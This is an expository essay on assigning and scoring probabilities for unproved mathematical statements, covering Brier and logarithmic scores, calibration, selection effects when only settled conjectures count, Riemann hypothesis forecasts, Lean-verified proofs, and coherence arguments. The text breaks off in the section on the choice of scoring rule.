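# Scoring rules and calibration for probabilities assigned to mathematical statements

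## Probabilities for unproved statements and how forecasts are scored

Mathematicians, forecasters and AI systems regularly assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or refuted, even though these statements are true or false regardless of what anyone believes. They do so for practical reasons. A researcher with one free year has to guess which conjecture is worth working on, and an engineer who builds a cipher on the difficulty of factoring large numbers relies on an unproved claim. Most of the tools for judging such probabilities come from weather forecasting, where people have long compared stated chances of rain with how often it actually rained. It is less obvious that these tools also work for theorems.

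The standard example is the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Nobody knows this digit, because record computations have reached only on the order of 10^14 digits, and no computer that anyone could build would reach it. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people, if asked for the digit, would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. They would do so even though the digit is fixed, not random, and nobody had proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. People can also update these probabilities sensibly. In an example from MacFie (2017), *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, someone who learns that the digit is odd rules out the even digits and gives 1/5 each to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

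A credence is a degree of belief of this kind, stated as a number from 0 to 1. On the usual interpretation, which MacFie adopts, someone with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it is. Nobody will ever pay out on this ticket, but the same ticket on the 10^16th digit, which larger machines may well reach, would be an ordinary bet. The buyer would not need to think that anything about pi was left to chance.

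Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains because a reasoner has not computed or proved enough. Uncertainty about tomorrow's rain is different, because there the reasoner lacks an observation. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the reasoner locked in a room with unlimited paper and time. The reasoner could eventually compute any given digit of pi but could not work out whether it will rain.

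### Why standard probability theory has no place for such credences

Ordinary probability theory works well for the rain but badly for the digit. Its axioms give probability 1 to every logical truth, and theorems follow logically from the axioms of mathematics, so anyone who is certain of those axioms must be certain of every theorem. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. By that standard, the person who gives credence 1/10 to each of the ten statements about the digit is wrong about all of them, because one should have credence 1 and the other nine should have credence 0.

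Requiring certainty in every logical truth looks too harsh even in tiny cases. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to find out whether the formula ((p → q) → p) → p is true in every case. The formula is true in every case, so the probability axioms require the student to be certain of it from the start. But the student is surely not irrational to begin the table unsure and grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

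The American statistician Leonard Savage, who had built one of the main theories of personal probability, raised the problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, which would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any such attempt would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and held that the problem arises whenever a person has not noticed that one statement follows from others, and that it has little to do with pi in particular.

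The theory did not cover probabilities that can change through thought alone, with no new observation. The British statistician I. J. Good called these probabilities "dynamic" and used chess as an illustration. Both players can see the whole board, but a player's estimate of the chance of winning changes as the player works through more variations.

Prime numbers show the same thing with exact figures. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, defines a number n as 1,000,000 plus the number formed by five consecutive digits of 2^1200, starting at the 201st digit. About 7% of the integers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so 7% is a reasonable credence that n is prime before any calculation. The five digits are 06441, so n is 1,006,441. The last digit is 1, so neither 2 nor 5 divides n, and about 18% of the numbers in that range with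 this property are prime. The digits add up to 16, so 3 does not divide n either, and the share rises to 27%. Division by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, which raises the share to nearly 32%. None of the rest of the 168 primes below 1,000 divides n, so n is prime. Calculation alone raised the credence from 7% to 100%, with no new observations of the world.

Reasoning can also change a credence by revealing a connection between statements. In a discussion below Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. This person already knows the area of a flat ring, and then learns that the formula gives that area when the height is set to zero, as a correct formula must. If the person had given 10% to the possibility that the formula is wrong and passes this check anyway,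 the new credence is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

### Gödel's remark, Boolos's question and the sceptic

The logician Kurt Gödel thought that one could already estimate the probabilities of some general statements about the integers. His example, quoted by MacFie, is that for each n there is at least one nonzero digit between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of pi. Gödel wrote that the probability of this converges toward 1 as one verifies it for greater and greater n. The logician George Boolos commented that one may doubt whether it makes sense to ask what the probability is once the proposition has been verified up to n = 1,000,000, or at which n the probability would exceed 0.999.

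A simple model that treats the digits of pi as independent random draws from 0 to 9 assigns a probability to Boolos's proposition. There are n² − n − 1 digits between the n-th and the n²-th, so the chance that all of them are zero is 1 in 10 to the power n² − n − 1. For n = 2 the only digit in between is 1, so the proposition holds in that case. For n = 3 the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000, and all the later cases together add almost nothing. Under this model, the probability that the proposition is true passes 0.999 after one check. After a million checks, the chance of failure is about 1 in 10 to the power of one trillion.

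That last figure isn't a reasonable measure of anyone's confidence, because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Pi's digits could have some undiscovered regularity, and the chance of that, however small, is enormously larger than the figure itself. Boolos's question therefore becomes how confident one should be that pi's digits behave like random ones. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* tries to answer part of this question by using Bayesian inference to measure how strongly the known digits of pi and three other constants support the hypothesis that each digit occurs equally often. The support is overwhelming, but a credence also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before anyone looked at the digits, and people may differ about that.

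One objection to assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is that a given statement is either true or false, and we cannot run it repeatedly to see how often it holds, so its only correct probability is 0 or 1. Gowers answers with the example of a tossed coin covered by a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, yet it still makes perfect sense to call the probability of heads 1/2. This is a good reply to the idea that settled facts cannot have probabilities, but Gowers goes on to say that it is less effective against the point about repetition, because the coin belongs to an obvious series of tosses and a conjecture does not obviously belong to a series of anything. Gottlob Frege raised a similar worry in the nineteenth century, in a passage that MacFie cites, that mathematics lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable in other fields.

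One can assign a probability to the statement that 1,006,441 is prime by placing the number in a series and using the proportion of primes in that series, but the result depends on the series chosen. Of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000, 7% are prime. Among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which also include 1,006,441, the proportion is 27%. Each figure is right for a reasoner who has done only the arithmetic needed to place the number in that series, though neither is the true probability that it is prime.

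The sceptic is therefore right on a narrow point. For a single statement, the best possible answer is its truth value, and nothing in the statement singles out 0.27 or 0.6 as the next best. MacFie accepts this and concludes that one should judge general methods of assigning credences across a whole set of statements, rather than single values. Franklin, in *Non-Deductive Logic in Mathematics*, would grant the sceptic less. He holds that the evidence for a conjecture bears on what it is objectively rational to believe, and that this relation is not merely subjective. The two positions are closer than they sound, because evidence can make it irrational to lower one's credence in a conjecture after it passes a severe test, yet not determine whether the credence should now be 0.9 or 0.97. A theorem gives the frequency of primes, but for most conjectures no theorem supplies a frequency, which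 may be why mathematicians, as Gowers observes, tend to say "almost certainly" rather than give a figure.

### Scoring rules

To judge a method over many statements one needs a way of marking each answer. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a credence and the statement's truth value into a penalty, so lower is better. Write q for the reported credence, and let y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Cosma Shalizi's teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the two most common rules, here in a slightly different form:

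Brier score = (y − q)²

Logarithmic score = −ln q if the statement is true, and −ln(1 − q) if it is false

A reasoner who always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 on every statement. The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. A credence of 0.99 in a falsehood gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. At a credence of 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises to 6.9. Complete certainty in a falsehood gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

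Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a reporter who wants the lowest expected penalty can get it only by reporting the credence he or she actually holds. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the credence the reporter holds and q the one the reporter states. By the reporter's own lights the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q equals p. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is also zero only at q = p.

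Some reasonable-looking formulas do not reward honest reporting. If the penalty is the distance between y and q, a reporter with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.3 for saying 1. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* is to show that this rule pushes everyone with a credence above one half to report 1 and everyone below one half to report 0.

MacFie explicitly acknowledges that the proof takes an expectation over a mathematical fact by treating its truth value as if it were the result of a toss with chance p. But p is only the reporter's credence, which can change with ten more minutes of work. The leftover term p(1 − p) is the penalty the reporter expects for answering honestly without settling the question. For a credence of 0.1 that a digit of pi is 7, it is 0.09. Computing the digit could be expected to save at most that much, so the computation is wasteful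 in Savage's sense if it costs more than 0.09, on whatever scale converts penalties into money.

### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

A single average score does not distinguish a reasoner's calibration from their discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated credences and frequencies. For example, about 90% of the statements to which a calibrated mathematician assigns 0.9 are true. Discrimination is the extent to which a reasoner gives higher credences to true statements than to false ones.

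A reasoner can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose 7% of the numbers in a range are prime. A reasoner who knows this and assigns each number a 0.07 probability of being prime is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. One who assigns 0.51 to every prime and 0.49 to every composite number discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the mean Brier score splits into parts that correspond roughly to these qualities. Sort N statements into groups, one for each credence the reasoner used. Group k has nₖ statements with credence qₖ, and a fraction fₖ of them are true. Let f be the fraction of true statements in the whole collection, its base rate. Then

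mean Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term, reliability, measures how far the credences lie from the frequencies, so it is zero for a calibrated reasoner. The second, resolution, measures how far the frequencies within the groups lie from the base rate. It has a minus sign because a reasoner who separates true statements from false ones should receive a lower penalty. Resolution is high even if the reasoner separates them in the wrong direction. Someone who gave 0.9 to every falsehood and 0.1 to every truth would have the highest possible resolution, but also a large reliability term. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the collection of statements and is largest when half of them are true.

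Suppose a reasoner looks at ten numbers for a few seconds each and states a credence that each is prime.

| n | Credence that n is prime | Fact | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | 0.1 | 13 × 17 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 247 | 0.1 | 13 × 19 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 253 | 0.1 | 11 × 23 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 277 | 0.1 | prime | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 259 | 0.5 | 7 × 37 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 263 | 0.5 | prime | 0.25 | 0.693 |
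| 211 | 0.8 | prime | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 223 | 0.8 | prime | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 239 | 0.8 | prime | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 287 | 0.8 | 7 × 41 | 0.64 | 1.609 |

The Brier scores add up to 2.10, so the mean is 0.21. The mean logarithmic score is 0.628. Both are slightly better than the 0.25 and 0.693 of a reasoner who always says 0.5. Two of the ten answers, those for 277 and 287, account for most of the penalty.

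The decomposition uses the frequency of true statements in each group, which is 0.25 at credence 0.1, 0.5 at credence 0.5, and 0.75 at credence 0.8. The base rate is 0.5.

- Reliability: (4 × 0.15² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.01
- Resolution: (4 × 0.25² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.25²)/10 = 0.05
- Uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The sum 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.25 is 0.21, as before. The reasoner has fairly good calibration but lacks resolution. Changing the three credences to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would remove the reliability term and lower the mean score only to 0.20.

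Ten statements are far too few to judge a real person's calibration with any confidence. If each of the four statements in the first group had a 10% chance of being true, independently of the others, at least one would still be true about 34% of the time. The fact that 277 is prime is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. Checking credences of 0.99 takes hundreds of statements at that level.

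A weather forecaster who has used all the data cannot eliminate the remaining error by thinking harder, but a reasoner can eliminate all error about whether these ten numbers are prime. None of them is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so dividing each by 7, 11 and 13 settles every case in at most thirty small divisions and allows a score of exactly 0. A mean of 0.21 might be respectable after a few seconds per number but would be poor after an hour, and the score does not record how much time was spent.

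### Truth, settlement and ability

All of this assumes that the credence concerns whether a statement is true. People also give probabilities for at least two related questions, and they do not always say which question they are answering.

One question to forecast is whether anyone will prove or refute the statement before some date. The answer depends on who works on the problem and on their funding and computers, so it brings back uncertainty about observations. A bet on this question can always be settled by the deadline, whereas a bet on the statement's truth may never pay out. MacFie notes that Gödel's proposition about pi may have neither a proof nor a refutation, in which case the outcome of the bet is undefined.

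The other question is whether a given reasoner, with given resources, can prove the statement. Gowers describes mathematicians planning their work by asking which statements are likely to be true and, separately, which are likely to have easy proofs. A student may be 99% sure that a lemma is true but see only a 20% chance of proving it that afternoon. We can score the second kind of probability quickly, by checking whether the student finds a proof in that time.

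If the standard of proof is sound, nobody can prove a false statement, so the credence that a particular reasoner will prove a statement by Friday should not exceed the credence that it is true, or the credence that somebody will settle it by Friday. Otherwise, the three numbers can differ widely. In 2023 Gowers, who described himself as a non-expert, gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, at least a 90% chance of being true. Someone who agreed might also have given a 5% chance that anyone would settle it within ten years. If it were proved in that time, the credence of 0.9 in its truth would receive a Brier score of 0.01, and the credence of 0.05 in its being settled on time would receive 0.90.

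## Scoring only the statements that get settled

The simplest way to judge credences in unproved statements is to treat them like any other forecasts. A reasoner states a probability for each of many conjectures. After some of them are proved or refuted, a scorer averages the penalties on those to get the reasoner's track record.

Scoring only the settled statements requires no theory of rational belief. People who disagree about whether anyone should be certain of every theorem can still agree on who forecast better. The scorer needs only a number and an outcome, so the same test works for a professor, a crowd of amateurs or a computer program. It also weakens the complaint that a conjecture belongs to no series of repeated trials, because the reasoner's own answers form a series. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to each of twenty conjectures cannot fairly blame the test for a poor score if mathematicians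 then prove ten and refute the other ten.

Forecasting platforms already keep records like this for other subjects. Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users submit, reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community forecast on the questions that resolved in 2021, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Unlike most forecasting questions, conjectures have no date by which the answer will be known, and the ones mathematicians settle are not a random sample of the ones they try.

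### What the reporter should say if only settled statements count

Suppose a reporter has credence p that a conjecture is true. The reporter also thinks that somebody will settle it before the scoring ends with probability a if it is true, and with probability b if it is false. Write S(q, 1) for the penalty that a report of q receives if the conjecture turns out to be true, and S(q, 0) for the penalty if it turns out to be false. A conjecture that stays open costs nothing, so the expected penalty is

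p·a·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·b·S(q, 0).

Let s = pa + (1 − p)b, which is the overall chance of settlement, and let r = pa/s. The expected penalty is then

s·[r·S(q, 1) + (1 − r)·S(q, 0)].

The factor s does not depend on q, and the expression in brackets is the expected penalty for someone with credence r. Under any strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore r, the probability that the conjecture is true given that somebody settles it.

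The best report can be far from the reporter's credence p. Suppose a reporter has credence 0.8 that a conjecture is true, and thinks it has a 10% chance of being settled if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The probability that it is true and gets settled is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is false and gets settled is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The best report is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12) = 0.4, so a reporter who thinks the conjecture is probably true should say that it is probably false. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.08 for honestly reporting 0.8 and 0.048 for reporting 0.4.

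An honest reporter also ends up with a misleading record. If 800 of a thousand conjectures like this one are true, a reporter who gives each a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated on the full thousand. But if mathematicians prove 80 of the true ones and refute 120 of the false ones, only 40% of the settled conjectures are true, and the reporter looks overconfident. If they instead settled 60% of the true conjectures and 10% of the false ones, 96% of the settled conjectures would be true, and the same reporter would look underconfident.

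In terms of odds, the relation is

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × a/b.

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If true and false conjectures are equally likely to get settled, the best report is the honest one, even if people settle only one conjecture in a hundred. If only a counterexample could settle a conjecture, a is zero and the best report is also zero, however strongly the reporter believes the conjecture.

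Asking whether somebody will prove the conjecture by a certain date doesn't recover p either. *Gambling on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2006) discusses a contract that paid out if somebody proved the hypothesis by 2020. In the example above, the right price for such a contract would be 0.08, although the credence in the conjecture is 0.8.

### The Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus

To score only statements that get settled, Metaculus writes that condition into the question. If the condition fails, Metaculus annuls the question and nobody receives a score. One such question is *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true if it is proved by 2100?* The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part 1/2. In a copy of the question from December 2024, the community forecast was 92%, from 63 forecasters, with a displayed range of 88.7% to 97%.

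If the condition is taken literally, everyone could safely enter 100%, because a hypothesis that somebody has proved is true. Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, an essay on the platform from about 2021, links to the question with the word "settled" in place of the second "proved", and a forecast of 92% makes sense only on that reading. On the literal reading, the only realistic outcomes are "Yes" and annulment, and Metaculus warns that such questions are biased and create bad incentives.

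The 92% is best read as an estimate of r. The essay gives the hypothesis a 90% chance of being true and notes that this agreed with the community's forecast at the time. But the two numbers should agree only if the hypothesis is about equally likely to be settled whether it is true or false. The table shows what credence in the hypothesis would make 0.92 the best report under different assumptions.

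| Chance of settlement by 2100 if true, compared with if false | Credence in truth |
|---|---|
| Five times as high | 0.70 |
| Twice as high | 0.85 |
| Equal | 0.92 |
| Half as high | 0.96 |

There were some reasons to expect the chance to be higher if the hypothesis was true. Metaculus' essay argues that any counterexample would probably be too large for a computer search to find. The incentives also favored a proof. Knill (2026), in *Sarnak's talk of April 15, 2026*, reports that the number theorist Peter Sarnak quipped that a disproof would not win the hypothesis's million-dollar prize, though he hinted that somebody else would probably pay. None of this gives a ratio, so we can't use the 92% to work out what the forecasters believed about the hypothesis itself.

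On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Scored against a truth value of 1, the forecast of 0.92 gets a Brier score of 0.0064 and a logarithmic score of 0.083. If the hypothesis had been refuted, the scores would have been 0.85 and 2.53.

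These are good scores, but a single outcome barely separates forecasters. The ends of the displayed range, 0.887 and 0.97, get Brier scores of 0.0128 and 0.0009, and the proof was only 1.09 times as probable under the higher forecast as under the lower. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who expected proofs to be much easier to find than refutations would also have entered 0.92, and would have received the same score as a forecaster with a credence of 0.92 who expected no difference.

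On Metaculus's own scores, by contrast, higher is better. Under what its *Scores FAQ* calls the Baseline score, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points, a perfect forecast earns 100, and 92% on a true statement earns about 88. The platform averages this score over the planned life of the question and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. If a question ran from the start of 2021 to the end of 2100 and resolved in November 2026, someone who had held 92% throughout would receive between 6 and 7 points. On many questions, this rule stops people from gaming the score. For example, a question about a Moon landing before 2030 can resolve early only as "Yes". Without the rule, a forecaster could enter nearly 100% at the start and lower it towards the end.

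### Statements that settle late or never

Some statements are independent of the usual axioms of mathematics, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. It holds in some structures that satisfy the axioms and fails in others, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a truth value. If it has none, the scoring rule has no outcome to compare with the assigned probability. MacFie avoids this problem by restricting the theory to decidable problems, in which an algorithm can settle every case.

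Another option is to make independence one of the outcomes. A play-money market on the website Manifold, *Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?*, did this for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In October 2025 its prices gave 89% to "provably true", 7% to "provably false", 3% to "unprovably true" and 1% to "unprovably false". A commenter explained why the last outcome is impossible. If the hypothesis were false, there would be a zero some distance from the line where it should be. One could divide part of the region where zeros can occur into a grid, calculate whether each cell contains a zero, and repeat this with a finer grid over a larger part. After finitely many steps, this search would find the zero off the line and refute the hypothesis.

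The same holds for any claim that every whole number passes some mechanical check. If the claim is false, a finite calculation refutes it, but if it is true, there may be no proof. The selection effect therefore remains even with unlimited time. Suppose a reporter has a credence of 0.8 in such a claim and thinks that, if it is true, there is an even chance that no proof exists. Given unlimited time, the best report is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The effect was tiny for the Riemann hypothesis. With the impossible outcome removed, the market's prices imply a 92.9% chance that the hypothesis is true and a 92.7% chance that it is true if it is eventually settled.

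A separate outcome for independence also helps only if somebody proves independence. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) counts such a proof as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. But a statement can be independent without anyone ever finding out, and then it stays open.

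Even when a statement is certain to be settled, the answer may come too late for a score to be useful. The Metaculus question *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) concerns the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Forecasting closed in July 2025, and the question is scheduled to resolve in September 2311. Today's forecasters can't learn from a score calculated in 2311, and nobody can use it now to decide whom to trust.

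Giving more weight to conjectures that settle early brings the selection effect back, even if every conjecture is eventually settled. Suppose that a conjecture would take 50 years to prove if true and 10 years to refute if false, and that the penalty loses 3% of its weight each year. A proof then counts for 0.97^50, or about 0.22, and a refutation for 0.97^10, or about 0.74. With these weights in place of a and b in the formula, a reporter with a credence of 0.8 should report 0.54.

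### What counts as settled

The calculations so far assume that everyone agrees on whether a statement is settled. The usual standard is acceptance by experts. The rules of another Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, require a proof to pass peer review, appear in a prestigious journal and win recognition from leading experts. Alpöge's proof met the Lean community's standard within a day, but journal review usually takes months or years. The same forecast can therefore have a score under one standard but not yet under the other.

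In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be a general standard. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that it had generated in 11 days.

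A Lean certificate shows that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the conjecture people were forecasting. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A scorer who relied on this version would heavily penalize anyone who was almost certain of the real theorem.

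Such mismatches occur in practice. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a careless scorer could easily have counted all 290 main theorems as certified. Ordinary proofs can fail too, and a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without Lean code.

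In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) use AI-generated proofs and disproofs to find errors of this kind in a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Such errors probably distort a track record out of proportion to their number, because a slip like the stray zero often makes a statement trivial to settle, so mistaken statements are likely to be among the first scored.

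The Lean and Mathlib communities took the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent programs confirmed that this was exactly the statement Alpöge had proved. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several independently written proof checkers accepted the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Together, these checks are very strong grounds for entering the outcome as 1 in the scoring rule.

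The abc conjecture shows what happens without such a certificate. It concerns whole numbers x + y = z with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide x, y or z. For 1 + 8 = 9, d is 2 × 3 = 6, so z is larger than d. The conjecture is that z rarely exceeds d by much. More precisely, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have z greater than d^(1+ε).

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. That November, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that a proof counts only if it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap near the end of Mochizuki's argument, and he replied that they had oversimplified it. The journal PRIMS published the papers in 2021, but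 experts still disagreed about the proof.

Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians trying to check the argument in Lean, traced the difficulty to one step for which it could not find a complete proof. As of July 2026, it had not decided whether the step is a real gap or something the group had failed to understand. Mochizuki has started a separate Lean project, which *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents as a means of communication. The blog post *Some Notes on AI* is more critical and says that Mochizuki's few supporters have been unable to explain the step to anyone else.

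If publication in a journal counts as settlement, someone who gave the abc conjecture a credence of 0.9 in 2011 has had a Brier score of 0.01 since 2021. If settlement requires broad expert agreement or a complete Lean proof, that person still had no score in July 2026. A confirmed gap in the published proof would cancel the score of 0.01 but not replace it with a bad one, because a gap would not show that the conjecture is false.

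The best a scorer can do is choose the standard before anyone forecasts. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract, appoints named people to resolve some of its most important questions, and may change a resolution that turns out to be wrong. Choosing the standard in advance makes the scoring fair to forecasters, but statements can still be resolved incorrectly if the standard is lax.

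### What the repairs can fix

Fixing the list of statements in advance prevents people from choosing them afterwards. Otherwise a forecaster could publish fifty credences and later discuss only the successful ones, or a company could leave out the conjectures on which its model did badly. Firsching and colleagues test AI systems on frozen subsets of their collection, which include conjectures that were open at the time, and scorers could also use such subsets for credences. A fixed list also shows how many statements are still open. But it doesn't affect which statements get settled, so the best report on each is still r.

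The list may also be unrepresentative from the start. The Millennium Prize Problems are an example, because the Clay Institute selected them in 2000 from problems that were still unsolved. Drawing statements at random from a defined collection, such as every conjecture stated in a given journal over ten years, solves this part of the problem, but the results then apply only to that collection.

Even a random sample leaves the share of true statements in the whole collection uncertain if many of the sampled statements stay open. If the thousand conjectures above were a random sample, with 80 proved, 120 refuted and 800 open, that share could be anywhere from about 8% to about 88%. To narrow this range, researchers would have to settle more of the sample, including the statements that nobody finds interesting. A random sample of fifty statements, all settled, would give a better estimate than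 a thousand with 800 left open.

The scorer can correct the formula by multiplying the penalty by 1/a if somebody proves the conjecture and by 1/b if somebody refutes it. In the example, these weights are 10 and 1.67. The expected penalty becomes p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0), so the honest report of 0.8 is again the best. The weights have to differ between true and false statements. Multiplying every penalty by 5, because 20% of conjectures like this one get settled, would leave the best report at 0.4.

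But nobody knows a or b. To estimate a from past conjectures, the scorer would need to know how many true ones are still open, which is part of what the exercise was supposed to find out. Errors in these estimates distort the reports. If the scorer thinks that a is 20% when it is really 10%, the best report in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.67. The reporter can't supply the figures either, because claiming a high chance of settlement reduces the weight and so the penalty. Weighting also makes the average very noisy when settlement is rare, since a single proof with a 1% chance of appearing counts a hundred times, and it can't help at all if a is zero.

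The only way to remove the selection effect completely is to use decidable statements and compute all the answers afterwards. Quick guesses about whether numbers are prime, like the ten scored earlier, meet this condition. Each statement is certain to be settled whether or not the number is prime, so a and b are both 1 and the best report is the reporter's actual credence. Settling them also takes minutes instead of centuries, and the scorer only needs more computing power than the reasoner had.

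The drawback is that these statements differ from the ones mathematicians most want to forecast. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, drew attention to a project that had checked the Riemann hypothesis in Lean for all zeros up to height 10^8. The computation took more than 240,000 processor hours, or about 27 years on a single processor, yet theHigherGeometer notes that the result was never in doubt. Almost any informed forecaster would have given it a credence close to 1, so people would have learned very little about those forecasters from scoring it.

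Numerical checks of the zeros are also weaker evidence for the full Riemann hypothesis than the number of zeros checked suggests. According to Metaculus' essay, some features of the zeros appear to depend on log log T, where T is the height. Log log T is about 2.9 at a height of 10^8 and only about 5.4 at 10^100, so the zeros a computer can reach may not be typical of the rest. Someone with an excellent record on statements that a computer can check may have learned mainly how small cases behave.

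## Coherence as the standard, and its demand for certainty about every theorem

We can't score a credence in a statement until someone settles whether the statement is true. We can check coherence, or obedience to the probability axioms, at once, because it depends only on how a reasoner's credences relate to one another. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to a statement A and 0.6 to its negation is incoherent whether or not A is true, because the axioms require the two credences to add up to 1.

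The accuracy argument against assigning 0.6 to both A and not-A is that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 receive a lower penalty whichever statement is true. Exactly one of the two is true, so the Brier scores for the first pair always add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while those for the second add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Philosophers say that the second pair dominates the first. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with totals of 1.43 and 1.39.

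The general reason is geometric. The reasoner's credences in A and not-A are the coordinates of a point in the plane. The truth is at (1, 0) if A is true and at (0, 1) if A is false, and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the reasoner's point to the true corner. Coherent pairs of credences lie on the straight line between the two corners. Moving any other point straight towards that line brings it closer to both corners.

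With more statements there is one corner for each possible case, and the coherent credences are the weighted averages of the corners. Bruno de Finetti proved the result for the Brier score. The philosopher James Joyce turned it into an argument about rational belief in 1998, and Joel Predd and colleagues extended it in 2009 to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. As Pettigrew states their theorem, another set of credences dominates the reasoner's exactly when the reasoner's credences are not such a weighted average. Incoherent credences can also lead to sure losses in betting. Someone with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A regards $1.20 as a fair price for two tickets that together pay $1. MacFie cites a proof that such losses are possible exactly when another set of credences scores better in every outcome.

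### The choice of scoring rule

Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, objects that the proof depends on the squares and very little on the general idea of accuracy. Changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 invalidates the proof.

The effect is easier to see with cubes. Suppose that exactly one of three statements is true, and that the penalty on each is the cube of the distance between the credence and the truth value. Coherent credences of 1/3 each then cost (2/3)³ + 2 × (1/3)³ = 0.370, whichever statement is true. Credences of 0.41 each, which add up to 1.23, cost only 0.59³ + 2 × 0.41³ = 0.343. Under this penalty the incoherent set dominates the coherent one. (With only two statements, A and not-A, cubes still favor credences that add up to 1.)

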